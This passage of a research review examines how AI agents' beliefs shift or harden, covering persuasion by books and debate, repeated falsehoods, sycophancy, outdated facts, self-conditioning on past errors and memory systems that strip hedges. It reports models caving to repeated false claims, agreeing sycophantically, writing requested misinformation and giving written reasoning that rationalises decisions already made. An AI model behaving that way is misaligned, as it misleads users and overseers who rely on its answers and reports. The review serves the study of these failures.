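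Framing may still explain some of the shift. Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, published in 1953, changed 47.1% of Grok 4's answers to questions on topics that included a TikTok ban, insurance for IVF and the cancellation of student debt. The book predates TikTok, so it cannot have supplied facts about it. The model may have applied Kirk's principles to new cases, or it may have inferred from the context what kind of speaker it should be, as in the persona experiments. The instruction to capture the spirit of the book makes the second explanation more likely, because the model's own summary, written in that spirit, came just before the question.

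### Whether the answers would have changed anyway

Geng and colleagues report no control in which they asked the same question twice with nothing in between. Because a model's words are sampled at random, some answers change by chance. If the probability of a "support" answer is p each time, two independent answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is about 10% when p is 0.95 and 42% when p is 0.7.

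The dilemmas were meant to have no obviously correct answer, so many of them may have been close calls for the models. Choosing questions on which two models had disagreed adds to the problem, because some of those disagreements will have been flukes that disappear when the question is asked again.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) gives some idea of the size of this noise. Models read an online post and a reply challenging it, then judged whether the reply would change their view. The experiment was run three times. Any two of GPT-5.5's runs agreed on at least 92.8% of the judgments, but agreement between runs was as low as 71% for MiniMax-M2.5, a less stable model. Noise like GPT-5.5's would explain little of the 54.7% for GPT-5 after debate, but it could easily explain the 1.7% after research and much of the 10% or so that several other models showed.

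If a model is simply asked the same question twice, noise should produce about as many changes from "support" to "oppose" as the other way round. After reading, more of the changes were towards the text's side than away from it, so they cannot all be noise. The debates don't allow this comparison, because the partner always argued against the model's first answer, so any change counts as a move towards the partner. GPT-5 also rated its agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, and these ratings moved an average of 29 points towards the other side. Noise alone could produce that shift only if the model had been answering almost at random.

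Ratings on the same scale cast doubt on some of the reading results. After reading Marx's *Capital*, Grok 4 changed 27.5% of its either-or answers, but its average rating moved by only a tenth of a point. After *The Conservative Mind*, the ratings moved by 54.7 points. The conservative texts clearly affected Grok 4. With the progressive texts, either shifts in opposite directions cancelled out or many of the changed answers had already been near the dividing line.

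A further control would be a nonpolitical text of the same length, to test whether a long context alone changes answers. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends random text of matching length for a similar purpose, in experiments on the effect of examples in a prompt. Length cannot explain why conservative and progressive books pushed answers in opposite directions, but it may have added to the number of changes.

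### Whether being persuaded is a fault

A large shift is not in itself a failure. People debate moral dilemmas partly to change their minds, and a model that never changed its views would be entrenched. Because the dilemmas have no agreed answers, Geng and colleagues could count changes but not judge which were improvements.

The models' shifts after reading are easier to criticise. A good reasoner expects a book called *Conservatism* to argue for conservatism, and might become more conservative if the arguments are better than expected or less so if they are worse. Over many such books, these shifts should average out to nearly zero, by the martingale property, but the models moved predictably towards whatever they were given to read. Their training data probably also included these famous books, or discussions of them, so the text was hardly new evidence. Although the martingale standard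 applies only loosely here, because "support gun control" is partly a matter of values rather than a factual claim, an agent whose political views depend on what it last read would still be a poor adviser.

A model's written reasoning may not be a reliable way to tell good persuasion from bad. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) examined cases where models changed their answers in a debate, and tested whether the new answer was already fixed after the model had read its peers' messages but before it had written any reasoning. This was true of 65.4% of the changes in Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 22.3% when the model reconsidered without hearing from anyone. The difference was smaller in a Llama model and nearly as large in a Gemma model. The model could have weighed the arguments while reading them, but the reasoning it wrote afterwards often explained a decision it had already made. Someone reading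 an agent's log should therefore not assume that the written argument caused the change.

How long a shift lasts also matters for a working agent. Geng and colleagues asked their final questions immediately after the activity and did not study whether the shifts last. A shift that disappears when the session ends does limited harm, unless the agent has recorded the changed view in its notes.

### The same false claim fifty times

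Repetition tests brittleness more cleanly than debate does, because a user who makes the same false statement fifty times provides no more evidence than one who makes it once. If a model gives in the thirtieth time, there is no new evidence to justify the change. Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona ran this test on seven models and published the results in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. According to ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026), they used 100 false statements, such as "A square has five sides", and put each one to a model 50 times in a single conversation.

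All seven models sometimes agreed with a falsehood. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on 0.08% of turns, or about 4 out of 5,000, and GPT-3.5 on 12.3%. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 statements the first time, but by the fiftieth repetition it affirmed 18 of them. Some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting a statement. In *Study*, the university's announcement, Kelley adds that all seven were more susceptible on obscure topics, as one would expect if weakly held beliefs are easier to change.

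The models also faced a user who argued with increasing insistence. DeepSeek-R1 did worst, apparently affirming falsehoods on 22.2% of turns, but it was often sarcastic and raters disagreed about what it meant. When the researchers presented earlier false answers again in a new conversation, four of the models corrected every one, although there were few to correct. Those errors were specific to the original conversation.

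All of these models are old, and GPT-3.5 dates from 2022. The wide gap between it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests that training can remove most of the effect, at least for falsehoods stated without argument.

Repetition also has limits. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) repeated the same passage in a model's context and found that its influence on the answer levelled off. The model's internal activity largely predicted which answers repetition would change, so some beliefs would survive any number of repeats. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), models played Twitter/X users who repeatedly saw the same statements in their feeds and later rated how true they were, and the effect of repetition depended on the model.

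### Agreeing without believing

Some of what looks like a changed belief may only be compliance. *When Helpfulness Backfires* tested models that could match brand names of medicines to their generic names almost perfectly, and asked them to write misinformation that contradicted this knowledge. GPT-4o complied in all 50 cases, but refused in 31 of the 50 when the prompt said it was allowed to. Permission to refuse is not evidence about medicines, so the first set of answers shows compliance rather than a new false belief.

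This distinction is often hard to draw for sycophancy, because a reply of "you're right" may reflect the model's belief or only politeness. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes an audit that asked five chatbots more than 40,000 questions about popular films and novels. Each chatbot produced true and false statements, labelled each one true or false, and then answered again after a nudge from the user. None was fully consistent. Claude resisted the nudges best, followed by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind (Stuff, 2026). Ignorance alone does not explain why chatbots accepted statements they had already labelled false, but the test cannot show whether their views had changed or they were only being polite.

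### Stubborn and oversensitive at once

An agent's earlier answers usually remain in its context, where they affect how it responds to disagreement. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of seeing an earlier answer from the effect of disagreement. The experiment asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then gave it advice from a fictitious second model, along with that model's supposed accuracy. In half of the trials the prompt showed Gemma's first answer, and in the other half it showed "xx" instead. The study measured Gemma's confidence from the probabilities Gemma gave to the two options.

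Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, Gemma never changed its answer, and seeing it raised Gemma's confidence well above what was justified, even though it provided no new information. In an easier task, Gemma abandoned the displayed answer in 74.5% of trials when the researchers had replaced its correct answer with a wrong one, compared with 8.8% when the displayed answer was its own, so it was not just copying what was displayed.

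These trials also include a control missing from Geng and colleagues' work, in which Gemma saw neither its first answer nor the advice and so was in effect answering the same question again. It sometimes changed its answer, mostly where it had been unsure, but on average its confidence matched an ideal reasoner's.

Opposing advice had far too much influence. With its first answer hidden, Gemma moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows in response to disagreement, but only 1.1 times as far in response to agreement. It's possible to see the error in single decisions. If the adviser is right with probability a and disagrees with an answer held with confidence p, the odds of that answer become

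p/(1 − p) × (1 − a)/a

Switching makes sense when this is below 1, which happens only when p is less than a. The table compares this rule with the confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Bayes' rule says switch below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

In the first row, the adviser is right half the time on a two-way choice, which is no better than chance, yet Gemma still usually gave up answers in which it had 75% confidence. The change was also abrupt, as Gemma nearly always switched below the threshold and nearly always kept its answer a little above it.

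Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma gave opposing advice about twice the proper weight even when its first answer was visible, after the team adjusted for the extra confidence that came from seeing that answer. In that case, Gemma's attachment to its visible answer and its overreaction to disagreement partly offset each other, which could make an agent look reasonable on average. The researchers also found the attachment in Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview, and the overreaction in the two of these models whose probabilities they could read.

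A coding agent with both biases would hold on to its remark about the refund test as long as no one contradicted it, but would drop it too readily once another agent did.

### Drift that levels off

The experiments so far might suggest that a model's views wander further the longer an interaction lasts. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift tends to settle at a stable level. They compared a model with a stronger one, GPT-4.1, which saw the same conversation and the original goal. At each turn t they measured how much the two models' probabilities for the next words differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

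D_t = Σ_y q_t(y) log(q_t(y) / p_t(y))

Here q_t(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to output y, and p_t(y) is GPT-4.1's. The divergence is zero if the models agree exactly. Dongre and colleagues then describe how it changes from one turn to the next:

D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + noise − δ_t

The function g is the model's own tendency to move away from or back towards GPT-4.1's behaviour, and δ_t is the effect of any correction, such as a reminder of the goal. If g lowers the divergence when it is high and raises it when it is low, the divergence settles around an equilibrium. In the simplest version, the average change is a + b × D_t with b negative, and the equilibrium is −a/b.

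They tested this with two tasks. In one, models rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules, such as using exactly three bullet points and an academic tone, while the user pressed for anecdotes and a chattier style. In the other, models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, for about ten turns. The divergence went up and down but did not keep growing. In the customer task, reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12%, and another model's ratings of how well the customers kept to their goals rose by 16% to 27%.

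The flat curves are decent evidence against runaway drift over ten turns, but the evidence for a force that pulls the model back is much weaker. If there were no such force and each turn's divergence were an independent random draw with average μ, the expected change after a turn with divergence D_t would be μ − D_t. That gives a slope of exactly −1 and an "equilibrium" at μ. Four of the six slopes that Dongre and colleagues fitted lie between −0.96 and −1.25. Another, for Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, is −2.44. Taken literally, that slope means that any distance from the equilibrium changes sign and grows by 44% each turn, so the divergence would never settle. With only eight turns to fit, the slopes are very weak evidence. Reminders did not always help either, since the estimated equilibrium for Llama-3.1-70B in the rewriting task rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

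Dongre and colleagues' divergence measure shows whether a model still behaves as GPT-4.1 would in pursuit of a known goal, which is different from whether its beliefs have changed. If both models read *The Conservative Mind* and moved to the right, the divergence might not change. It could also stay level if the tested model reversed its view of a fact that affects only a few words of its output. Their remedy does not carry over easily to beliefs. Reminding an agent of a fixed goal is harmless, but reminding it that it used to think the refund test was flaky could keep it from learning otherwise.

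Experiments on opinions support the claim that views settle. In *To Manipulate or Not* (2026), pairs of models discussed a topic for 20 rounds and rated their own positions. In one role, 79.6% of the models gave the same rating in each of the last three rounds, as did 70.0% in the other. Partners did not necessarily come to agree. The gap between them clearly narrowed when a model called Luna talked to another copy of itself, but widened when it talked to Gemini. Geng and colleagues also saw stated beliefs level off early. Together, these results suggest that a model's position often stops changing within a conversation. That position can still be far from what the evidence supports, and an agent that has settled on a false belief is in some ways worse off than one that is still wavering.

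### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated Geng and colleagues' experiment on the models of late 2026. The nearest evidence comes from *Jagged Judges* (2026), which tested models used to judge other text. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus argued against the judges' verdicts and often got them reversed. On a set of safety judgments called WildGuard, Claude Opus reversed 45.9% of the verdicts of other models and 61.5% of those from its own family. GPT-5.4 was more persuasive with other models, reversing 68.7% of their verdicts and 49.5% of those from its own family. Models are evidently still susceptible to argument, and how susceptible they are depends on who is arguing, so a single percentage for a model can be misleading.

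Such percentages also go out of date quickly. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) repeated its tests of how generously agents treat one another and found that one rate of giving rose from about 0.6 to 0.93 within days, although the model's name had not changed. The direction of several effects was more stable across versions than their size. Geng and colleagues' 54.7% applies to GPT-5 as it was in 2025, against one opponent and on one set of questions. Their broader finding, that hostile argument can change a model's views, is much more likely to hold for later models than the exact figure.

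## Why agents act on outdated facts and their own earlier mistakes

An agent can also go wrong by keeping a view after the facts have changed. Suppose a colleague of the coding agent posts a message at noon saying they have fixed the refund test. At two o'clock the test fails, and the agent dismisses the failure as flakiness, just as it did in the morning, even though the message is still in its context and the agent could probably quote it. Both older statements in the context and the agent's own earlier output can cause this kind of entrenchment.

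### When the current fact is already in the context

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, call this failure *state drift*, in which the current fact is in the context but the agent acts on an outdated or incomplete version of it. The term is easy to confuse with belief drift, but in state drift the world has usually changed while the agent's belief has not.

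To measure state drift, one has to be sure that the agent had the fact. Fan and colleagues used a version of LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories, that puts all the relevant evidence in the prompt. No one can blame a failure on a search that missed something. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong. Language models acting as judges then took each failure through a fixed list of questions and stopped at the first "yes":

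1. Was the needed fact missing from the context?
2. Was the reference answer itself unclear?
3. Did the agent fail to address what the question asked for?
4. Was the answer right but in the wrong format?
5. Did the agent make up an answer when it should have declined to give one?
6. Did it use the current fact but reason badly from it?

A failure counted as state drift only if none of the six questions ruled it out and the agent's answer matched an outdated or partial version of the facts. Each such case was then checked for other explanations, and 32% to 47% were reclassified, depending on the benchmark.

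On LongMemEval, judges from two model families classified 16 of the 36 failures (44.4%) as state drift. With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from 30% to 60%. State drift occurred on only about 5% of all the questions. Fan and colleagues also examined 200 failures in each of three kinds of multi-session task. State drift accounted for 63.5% of them in shopping, 38.5% in search and 19.0% in travel planning, where agents more often failed to address the question at all. The judges for these three tasks came from a single model family.

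The judges had limited agreement on which of the 36 LongMemEval failures were state drift. The DeepSeek judge applied the label to 23 and GPT-4o to 20, and they gave the same verdict on 25 cases, or 69%. Random labeling at those rates would have produced 52% agreement, so Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.37. Between two runs of the DeepSeek judge, kappa was 0.67. Two people also checked 12 cases, half of them chosen because they were in dispute. One person found state drift in one case and the other in three, while the judge had found it in six. Fan and colleagues therefore treat their rates as upper limits.

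The 44.4% figure also overstates the evidence that agents act on *outdated* facts, because at least one case counted as state drift involves no outdated fact. In that case, a user asks how many fish tanks they have, "including the one I set up for my friend's kid". The history mentions that one-gallon tank once, in passing. It also mentions a five-gallon tank, and a twenty-gallon tank that the user has named and discussed at length. The model answered two. Both judges called this state drift, but the model overlooked a fact that the user had barely mentioned, which is closer to forgetting than to entrenchment. The same may be true of many other cases, since ten of the sixteen came from questions that combine several sessions and only two from questions about updated facts.

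### Why the old value wins

The judges agreed very little on why the agent had used the wrong fact. Fan and colleagues therefore built a test, StateMemBench, in which they controlled the cause. It has 234 invented conversations, each with a wrong answer that a reader would reach by taking a shortcut. One shortcut is to trust whichever value came up most often. Another is to repeat an old total without recalculating it after one of the inputs has changed.

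With the whole conversation in its context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the current answer to 14.9% of the questions and the lazy reader's answer to 64.0%. Fan and colleagues designed the conversations to trap models, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in ordinary work, but they show that a model can have the full history and still use it badly.

Mentioning an old value can make a model more likely to use it, even when the mention says the value is outdated. In *When Context Changes* (2026), a user says they prefer visual learning, later switches to reading, and then remarks that "visual" was an earlier choice and is no longer current. Moving that remark closer to the final question raised the rate at which a Qwen model answered "visual" from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o never gave the old value.

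An outdated written summary can make an agent act on old information even when the conversation contains the correction. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) describes a test of seven models on conversations in which the user sets a rule and later revokes or changes it. Given only the conversation, the models enforced the old rule in 1 of 35 cases. When the researchers added a list of supposedly current rules that still included the old one, the models enforced it in 26 of 35. With a corrected list, they never did. An agent that seems to ignore a correction may therefore be relying on an outdated summary.

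Fan and colleagues found that tracing each fact's history before answering helps the model. They told it to list the first value, every revision and the current value, with turn numbers. It also had to let later statements replace earlier ones and recalculate any totals. In the control condition, the model received the same text and could write general notes of the same length. Across two models and six ways of storing memories, tracing beat the control by 15 to 32 percentage points on StateMemBench. But Fan and colleagues wrote both the benchmark's traps and the instructions for avoiding them. On LongMemEval, the difference for DeepSeek was between −5 and +5 points, so there is little evidence that tracing helps this model outside those traps.

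### Changes that a user only implies

People often don't announce that a preference has changed. A user who once asked for morning meetings might mention weeks later that they now work nights. A study from late 2026 tested whether nine models noticed such hints, using 27,720 items. Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said* (2026), an AI-written summary of the study, reports that the models were nearly perfect when users stated the change outright. When an event only implied the change, the models detected between 2.2% and 13.3% of changes, compared with 93.3% for people. On strictly unambiguous items, people detected 90.0% and the models 2.2%.

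These scores are worse than random guessing would produce, so the models must have been systematically choosing the preference that the user stated first. The researchers also ruled out that the models had lost the relevant text in a long context, and giving them more time to think did not solve the problem.

Rewording had a much larger effect. Accuracy rose by 52 points when the researchers presented the exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation, although the new wording contained no information about what the user wanted. By the definition given earlier, the models' answers were therefore brittle. They were also entrenched, since the event that should have changed them did not. The effect of rewording shows that the models did not hold firm beliefs about their users, even though the first result alone might suggest that they did. A firm belief would have survived a change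 of presentation.

A more charitable reading is that the model treats the wording as evidence about the task, even if it is no evidence about the user. A test that opens with a stated preference may look like a test of whether the model remembers it. The model might then answer with the old preference while believing that the user now wants something else. In that case, the 52 points partly reflect a change in how the model understood the question. Under either reading, a score from one framing does not reliably predict what the model will do in another.

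Barlark reports that the conversational wording behind this improvement also made assistants start to override preferences that users had stated explicitly. We would expect this if the wording simply made them more likely to revise. An assistant that revised its beliefs at every mention of a new job would get a perfect score on a test made up only of implied changes. A fair test also needs cases where the old value is still right, and StateMemBench includes some for this reason.

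### Forgetting, not noticing and not acting

Three different failures can produce the same bad action. The agent may have *forgotten* the new information, either because it has left the context or because the model overlooks it. It may remember the information but *fail to notice* that something else has changed as a result. Or it may *notice the change but not act on it*, so it states the updated belief while still acting on the old one.

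Test questions can distinguish these cases. In the table, the colleague has repaired the refund test, the test then fails, and the agent merges the code anyway.

| Failure | "What did your colleague do?" | "Is the refund test still flaky?" |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | "I don't know." | "Yes." |
| Not noticing | "They rewrote the test's timing code." | "Yes." |
| Not acting | "They rewrote the test's timing code." | "No, it should be reliable now." |

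The remedies differ as well. Showing a forgetful agent the message again may be enough. An agent that has not noticed the change needs to be prompted to work out what the message implies. Asking it the second question may do this, which is a reason to ask a copy of the agent instead. An agent that has noticed the change already knows the answer, so more information won't help.

The implied-revision study found some failures of the last kind. The researchers graded the models' written reasoning blind and found that some models had drawn the right conclusion about the user. According to Barlark, this did not make those models any more likely to choose the new preference.

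Models can also acknowledge a direct correction without revising their work. In *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), this gap between acknowledgment and revision was widest in coding tasks. It was modest overall, and not every model showed it. When an agent says it will make a change, a reviewer should still check the code.

More reasoning does not reliably close the gap either. When Fan and colleagues switched on DeepSeek's reasoning for 50 LongMemEval questions, its score fell from 84% to 76%, a difference small enough to be chance. The model corrected three of its mistakes but made seven new ones, including miscounting the fish tanks, which it had counted correctly without reasoning.

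### An agent's own answers as evidence

The Gemma experiment described earlier showed that a model sticks to an answer it can see. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) shows that an answer also affects the model's replies to other questions.

The experiment used 22 open models with 0.5 to 73 billion weights. In the main version, the model plays someone answering an opinion survey. The first question might be "Is chess a sport?", and Armstrong fills in the model's reply as either "Yes" or "No". The model then answers a second question, such as whether chess is physically demanding. The two conversations differ in exactly one token, so any difference in the second answer must come from that token.

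The filled-in reply changed the network's activity along a direction that was largely the same whether the questions were about chess, food or politicians. Removing this direction left at most 17% of the effect in any model, while removing a random direction left at least 75% in the models trained to follow instructions. But the models did not all respond to the direction in the same way. In one small Qwen model, changing only the system prompt (the instructions at the start of a conversation) reversed the response.

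Some of this consistency is reasonable when a model plays a survey respondent. A person who calls chess a sport may well also think it is demanding, so the first answer is evidence about the person the model is playing. A coding agent's guess that a test is flaky does not provide this kind of evidence.

### How past errors raise the error rate

Agents often fail at long tasks even if each step is independent of the others. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing t steps without a mistake is p^t. If p is 99%, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is only 37%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) investigated whether p itself falls as mistakes accumulate.

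In one experiment, models had a dictionary that mapped common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the *change* in the total was right, so an old mistake did not make every later turn wrong. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but their accuracy fell as the task went on.

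To test whether a growing context alone makes models less accurate, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' past answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning* and found that using a larger model did not eliminate it.

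Their explanation is that a model learns in training to continue a text in a likely way, and a long list of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. This resembles the persona experiments, except that the model takes on the role of someone careless at arithmetic instead of a ruthless assistant. If this explanation is right, the model can still add but has inferred from its earlier mistakes that the answers in this text are often wrong.

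Reasoning models did not have this problem. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were about equally accurate at turn 100 regardless of how many of their earlier answers were wrong, even if all of them were. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards such models for getting the right answer, not for continuing a text plausibly. The software also deletes their reasoning from earlier turns, which may let them start afresh each turn. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and asking them to check their answers only partly removed it.

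This result may not carry over fully to agents. The reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers and did not need to, because the dictionary and all the words were still in the context. A coding agent cannot redo its earlier work from the context in this way. It chose which files to open and which tests to run, and if it chose poorly, the evidence it needs may be missing. Sinha and colleagues report self-conditioning in more realistic agent tasks, including online shopping and household chores in a text-based simulation.

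Deleting earlier answers can work better than correcting them. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested models that answered questions about videos as clues arrived over several turns. LLaVA-Video-7B's accuracy rose by 1 point when the user told it that its earlier answer was wrong and asked it to revise, and by 22 points when its earlier replies were hidden. Corrections raised accuracy by 11 points for InternVL3.5-8B and by 3 to 6 points for GPT-4.1. Removing the replies worked about as well for those two models, and it didn't require knowing which replies were wrong. However, an agent can't discard everything it has written, because that text also contains its progress on the task.

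### How long a behaviour persists

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured persistence with a method they call History Echoes. They ran 100 conversations of 20 turns for each model on each of six sets of questions, and marked every answer for one behaviour: hallucination (giving a false answer), refusal or sycophancy. They then treated each conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Their measure is the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state, which mathematicians call the trace of the transition matrix. For hallucination it is

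trace = P(false after false) + P(true after true) = 1 + P(false after false) − P(false after true)

If earlier answers have no influence, the last two terms cancel and the trace is 1. On a set of trivia questions, the models gave a false answer 44% of the time after a false one and 32% after a true one, so the trace was 1.12. On one set of risky requests, the models refused 90% of the time after refusing and 33% after complying, for a trace of 1.57. The average trace over all six sets was 1.31.

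In such a chain, the influence of a single turn is multiplied by (trace − 1) at each step. After two turns, the 12-point difference for trivia would fall to 1.4 points and the 57-point difference for refusals to 32. Simhi and colleagues found that answers two and three turns back had a small effect of their own, so the real influence lasts a little longer.

These figures are hard to interpret because Simhi and colleagues put questions on similar topics next to each other. A model that knows little about medieval history will get several medieval questions wrong in a row, even if it cannot see its earlier answers. When the researchers shuffled the topics, most of the persistence disappeared. They conclude that conversation history matters mainly when the conversation is coherent, but shuffling would also have reduced the persistence if the similar questions had caused it.

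A further test on Llama-3.1-8B helps to separate the two explanations by comparing answers to the same question after different previous answers. The table gives the traces from both tests. The traces in the last column are sums of the probabilities that Simhi and colleagues report.

| Question set | Similar questions in a row (three models) | Same question, different history (Llama) |
|---|---|---|
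| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user is right | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user is wrong | 1.14 | 1.13 |

The average falls from 1.31 to 1.10. The columns are not strictly comparable, because the second test used one model and a selected set of questions, but much of the apparent persistence seems to have come from the questions. One false answer to a trivia question made another only about 3 points more likely. Sycophancy towards a user who was wrong persisted to almost the same degree in both tests. Giving in to the user may therefore be more likely to persist than a factual error.

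In the geometric half of History Echoes, Simhi and colleagues recorded the network's activity at the start of each answer, averaged it separately for turns with and without the behaviour, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 6 to 14 degrees for hallucination, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 34 to 67 for refusal, and it correlated with the trace at 0.78. When a model switched from one behaviour to the other, its activity turned through only 77% of the angle on average, as if some of the previous state remained. Simhi and colleagues call this a geometric trap.

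That description overstates the evidence. Shuffling the topics removed most of the persistence but changed the angles little, so a wide angle is not enough to keep a model in a state. Much of the correlation also comes from refusal scoring high on both measures and hallucination scoring low on both. The angle may just reflect how distinctly a network represents a behaviour.

### From a wrong inference at step 3 to a wrong decision at step 20

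In all these experiments, the model's answers did not affect the next question. An agent's conclusions, however, also determine what it looks at next, which can entrench a mistake even if the agent reasons well about everything it sees.

Suppose the refund code has a bug that makes the test fail on 30% of runs. At step 3, the coding agent sees the test fail and then pass. Given that evidence, the odds are 2 to 1 that the test is just flaky, but the agent writes "flaky test, rerun if it fails" and treats the question as settled. From then on, it gives the test up to three tries each time, records only whether it eventually passed, and never opens the log of a failed run.

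By step 20 the agent has done this eight times, and the test has passed every time. With the bug, the test has a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) of passing at least once in three runs. A flaky test that fails equally often has the same chance, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of flakiness should still be 2 to 1 after eight passes. If the agent instead takes each pass as mild support for flakiness and multiplies the odds by 1.5, they rise to 51 to 1, or a probability of 98%.

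The agent then opens a log, which shows that the refund was one cent short. Suppose this is 18 times as likely if the code has a bug as if the test is flaky. If the agent had started from odds of 2 to 1 in favor of a flaky test, the log would have brought them down to 1 to 9, and the agent would have started looking for the bug. Because it starts from 51 to 1, the log brings the odds down only to about 3 to 1, and the agent merges the code. The agent weighs the log correctly under Bayes' rule. Its mistake was to spend the earlier steps collecting results that could not have shown it was wrong, and then to count them as support.

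Some researchers call this kind of loop belief trapping. Switching on reasoning may not break it, because the logs needed to settle the question are not in the agent's context. It would help more if the agent asked, before each rerun, whether a bug in the code would change the result. If the agent doesn't ask this and writes "flaky test" in its notes, the error will outlast the session. The Martingale Score, which measures this kind of predictable change in belief, might detect a climb in confidence from 67% to 98% if many runs showed the same pattern, but it would not show that the agent had not read the logs.

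## How a passing claim becomes a stored fact

A wrong line in a notes file often starts as a reasonable remark. Suppose a colleague, Priya, tells the coding agent on Monday that the refund test might be flaky on the old build server. The agent repeats this in its working text, two compactions shorten it, and the agent copies what remains into its notes. The table shows how the remark might change along the way.

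| Where the remark is | Wording | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Working text | "Priya thinks the refund test may be flaky on the old server" | When she said it |
| First summary | "Refund test may be flaky on the old server" | Who said it |
| Second summary | "Refund test may be flaky" | Where it applied |
| Notes file | "Refund test is flaky" | How sure she was |

If the stored note omits the date, a later session can't tell whether Priya spoke before or after someone repaired the test. Without her name, the session doesn't know whom to ask. Without the server, it will dismiss failures on the new server too, and without "may" it will treat a suspicion as settled.

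In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) uses the term "factwashing" for a rewrite that keeps a claim but removes what a reader would need to check it or judge how far to trust it. Kwon gave ten hedged, second-hand remarks to mem0, a program that turns conversations into stored memories. One was a rumour that Alice had admin access after a reorganisation. mem0 stored that Alice had been promoted "around late July or early August 2026", although the remark contained no date. It stored eight of the ten remarks, and Kwon's automatic checker flagged five of these for lost qualifications. The checker also wrongly flagged one of five well-sourced remarks, so the test shows that the problem occurs but not how often.

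How often this happens depends heavily on the source material. Kwon examined stored memories that would mislead a later reader. When the source was conversation written to contain hearsay, 11 of 20 such memories had lost a hedge, a source, a "not" or a limit on where the claim applied. When it was business email, only 2 of 29 had. Nearly all of the other 27 were claims that the emails never made. Preserving hedges would not have prevented errors such as the memory that Lynn worked with Steve in logistics, which came from an email asking the two of them whether logistics could build a report.

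### Which loss changes what the agent does

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested how the wording of a memory affects an agent that controls access to files. The memory described Alice as an administrator, but she had permission only to view. When the claim was stated without qualification, all five models wrongly granted 81% of the requests. Attributing the claim to a user made almost no difference for four of them. Adding "probably" reduced wrong grants to zero for two Claude models and to between 24% and 40% for the other three, but "reportedly" had no effect on four of the five.

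Losing "may" therefore does more damage to the agent's next action than losing Priya's name, which matters when someone wants to check the claim. The agent couldn't check anything in this experiment, and that matters a great deal. When Kwon also let three of the models look Alice up in a staff directory, none of them wrongly granted a request.

A true remark can do the same harm once it is out of date. In another test, Alice had been promoted but then lost the role in a session that the memory program did not receive. Both mem0 and LangMem kept the promotion as a plain fact, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of 16 requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the conversation included the correction, both programs updated the memory and the agent wrongly granted no requests.

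### Counting the same evidence twice

An accurate note can still make an agent too confident if the agent counts the same evidence again when it reads the note. Suppose the agent starts at even odds that the refund test is flaky, then sees a result that is three times as likely if the test is flaky as if it isn't. The odds become 3 to 1, or 75%, and the agent writes the result in its notes. If it later mistakes the note for new evidence, it multiplies the odds by 3 again and reaches 9 to 1, or 90%.

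The second multiplication is wrong because the agent would have written the same note after that result whether or not the test was flaky:

P(note | result, flaky) / P(note | result, not flaky) = 1

A new session that has only the note should count it once and reach 75%. If the session also finds the original result in a log, or finds the same remark in two files, the agent has to recognise that both come from one observation to avoid counting it twice. This is hard when the note has no source or date.

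Losing a hedge makes this worse. Suppose the note reads "refund test is flaky" and the agent treats an unhedged statement as 19-to-1 evidence. Starting from even odds, it becomes 95% confident, when the original result justified only 75%. If it then finds that result in a log and counts it as separate evidence, the odds rise to 57 to 1, or 98%.

### The Personal Agent Sycophancy Benchmark

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Personal Agent Sycophancy Benchmark, which measures how often an agent saves a user's claim in its notes and relies on it in a later session.

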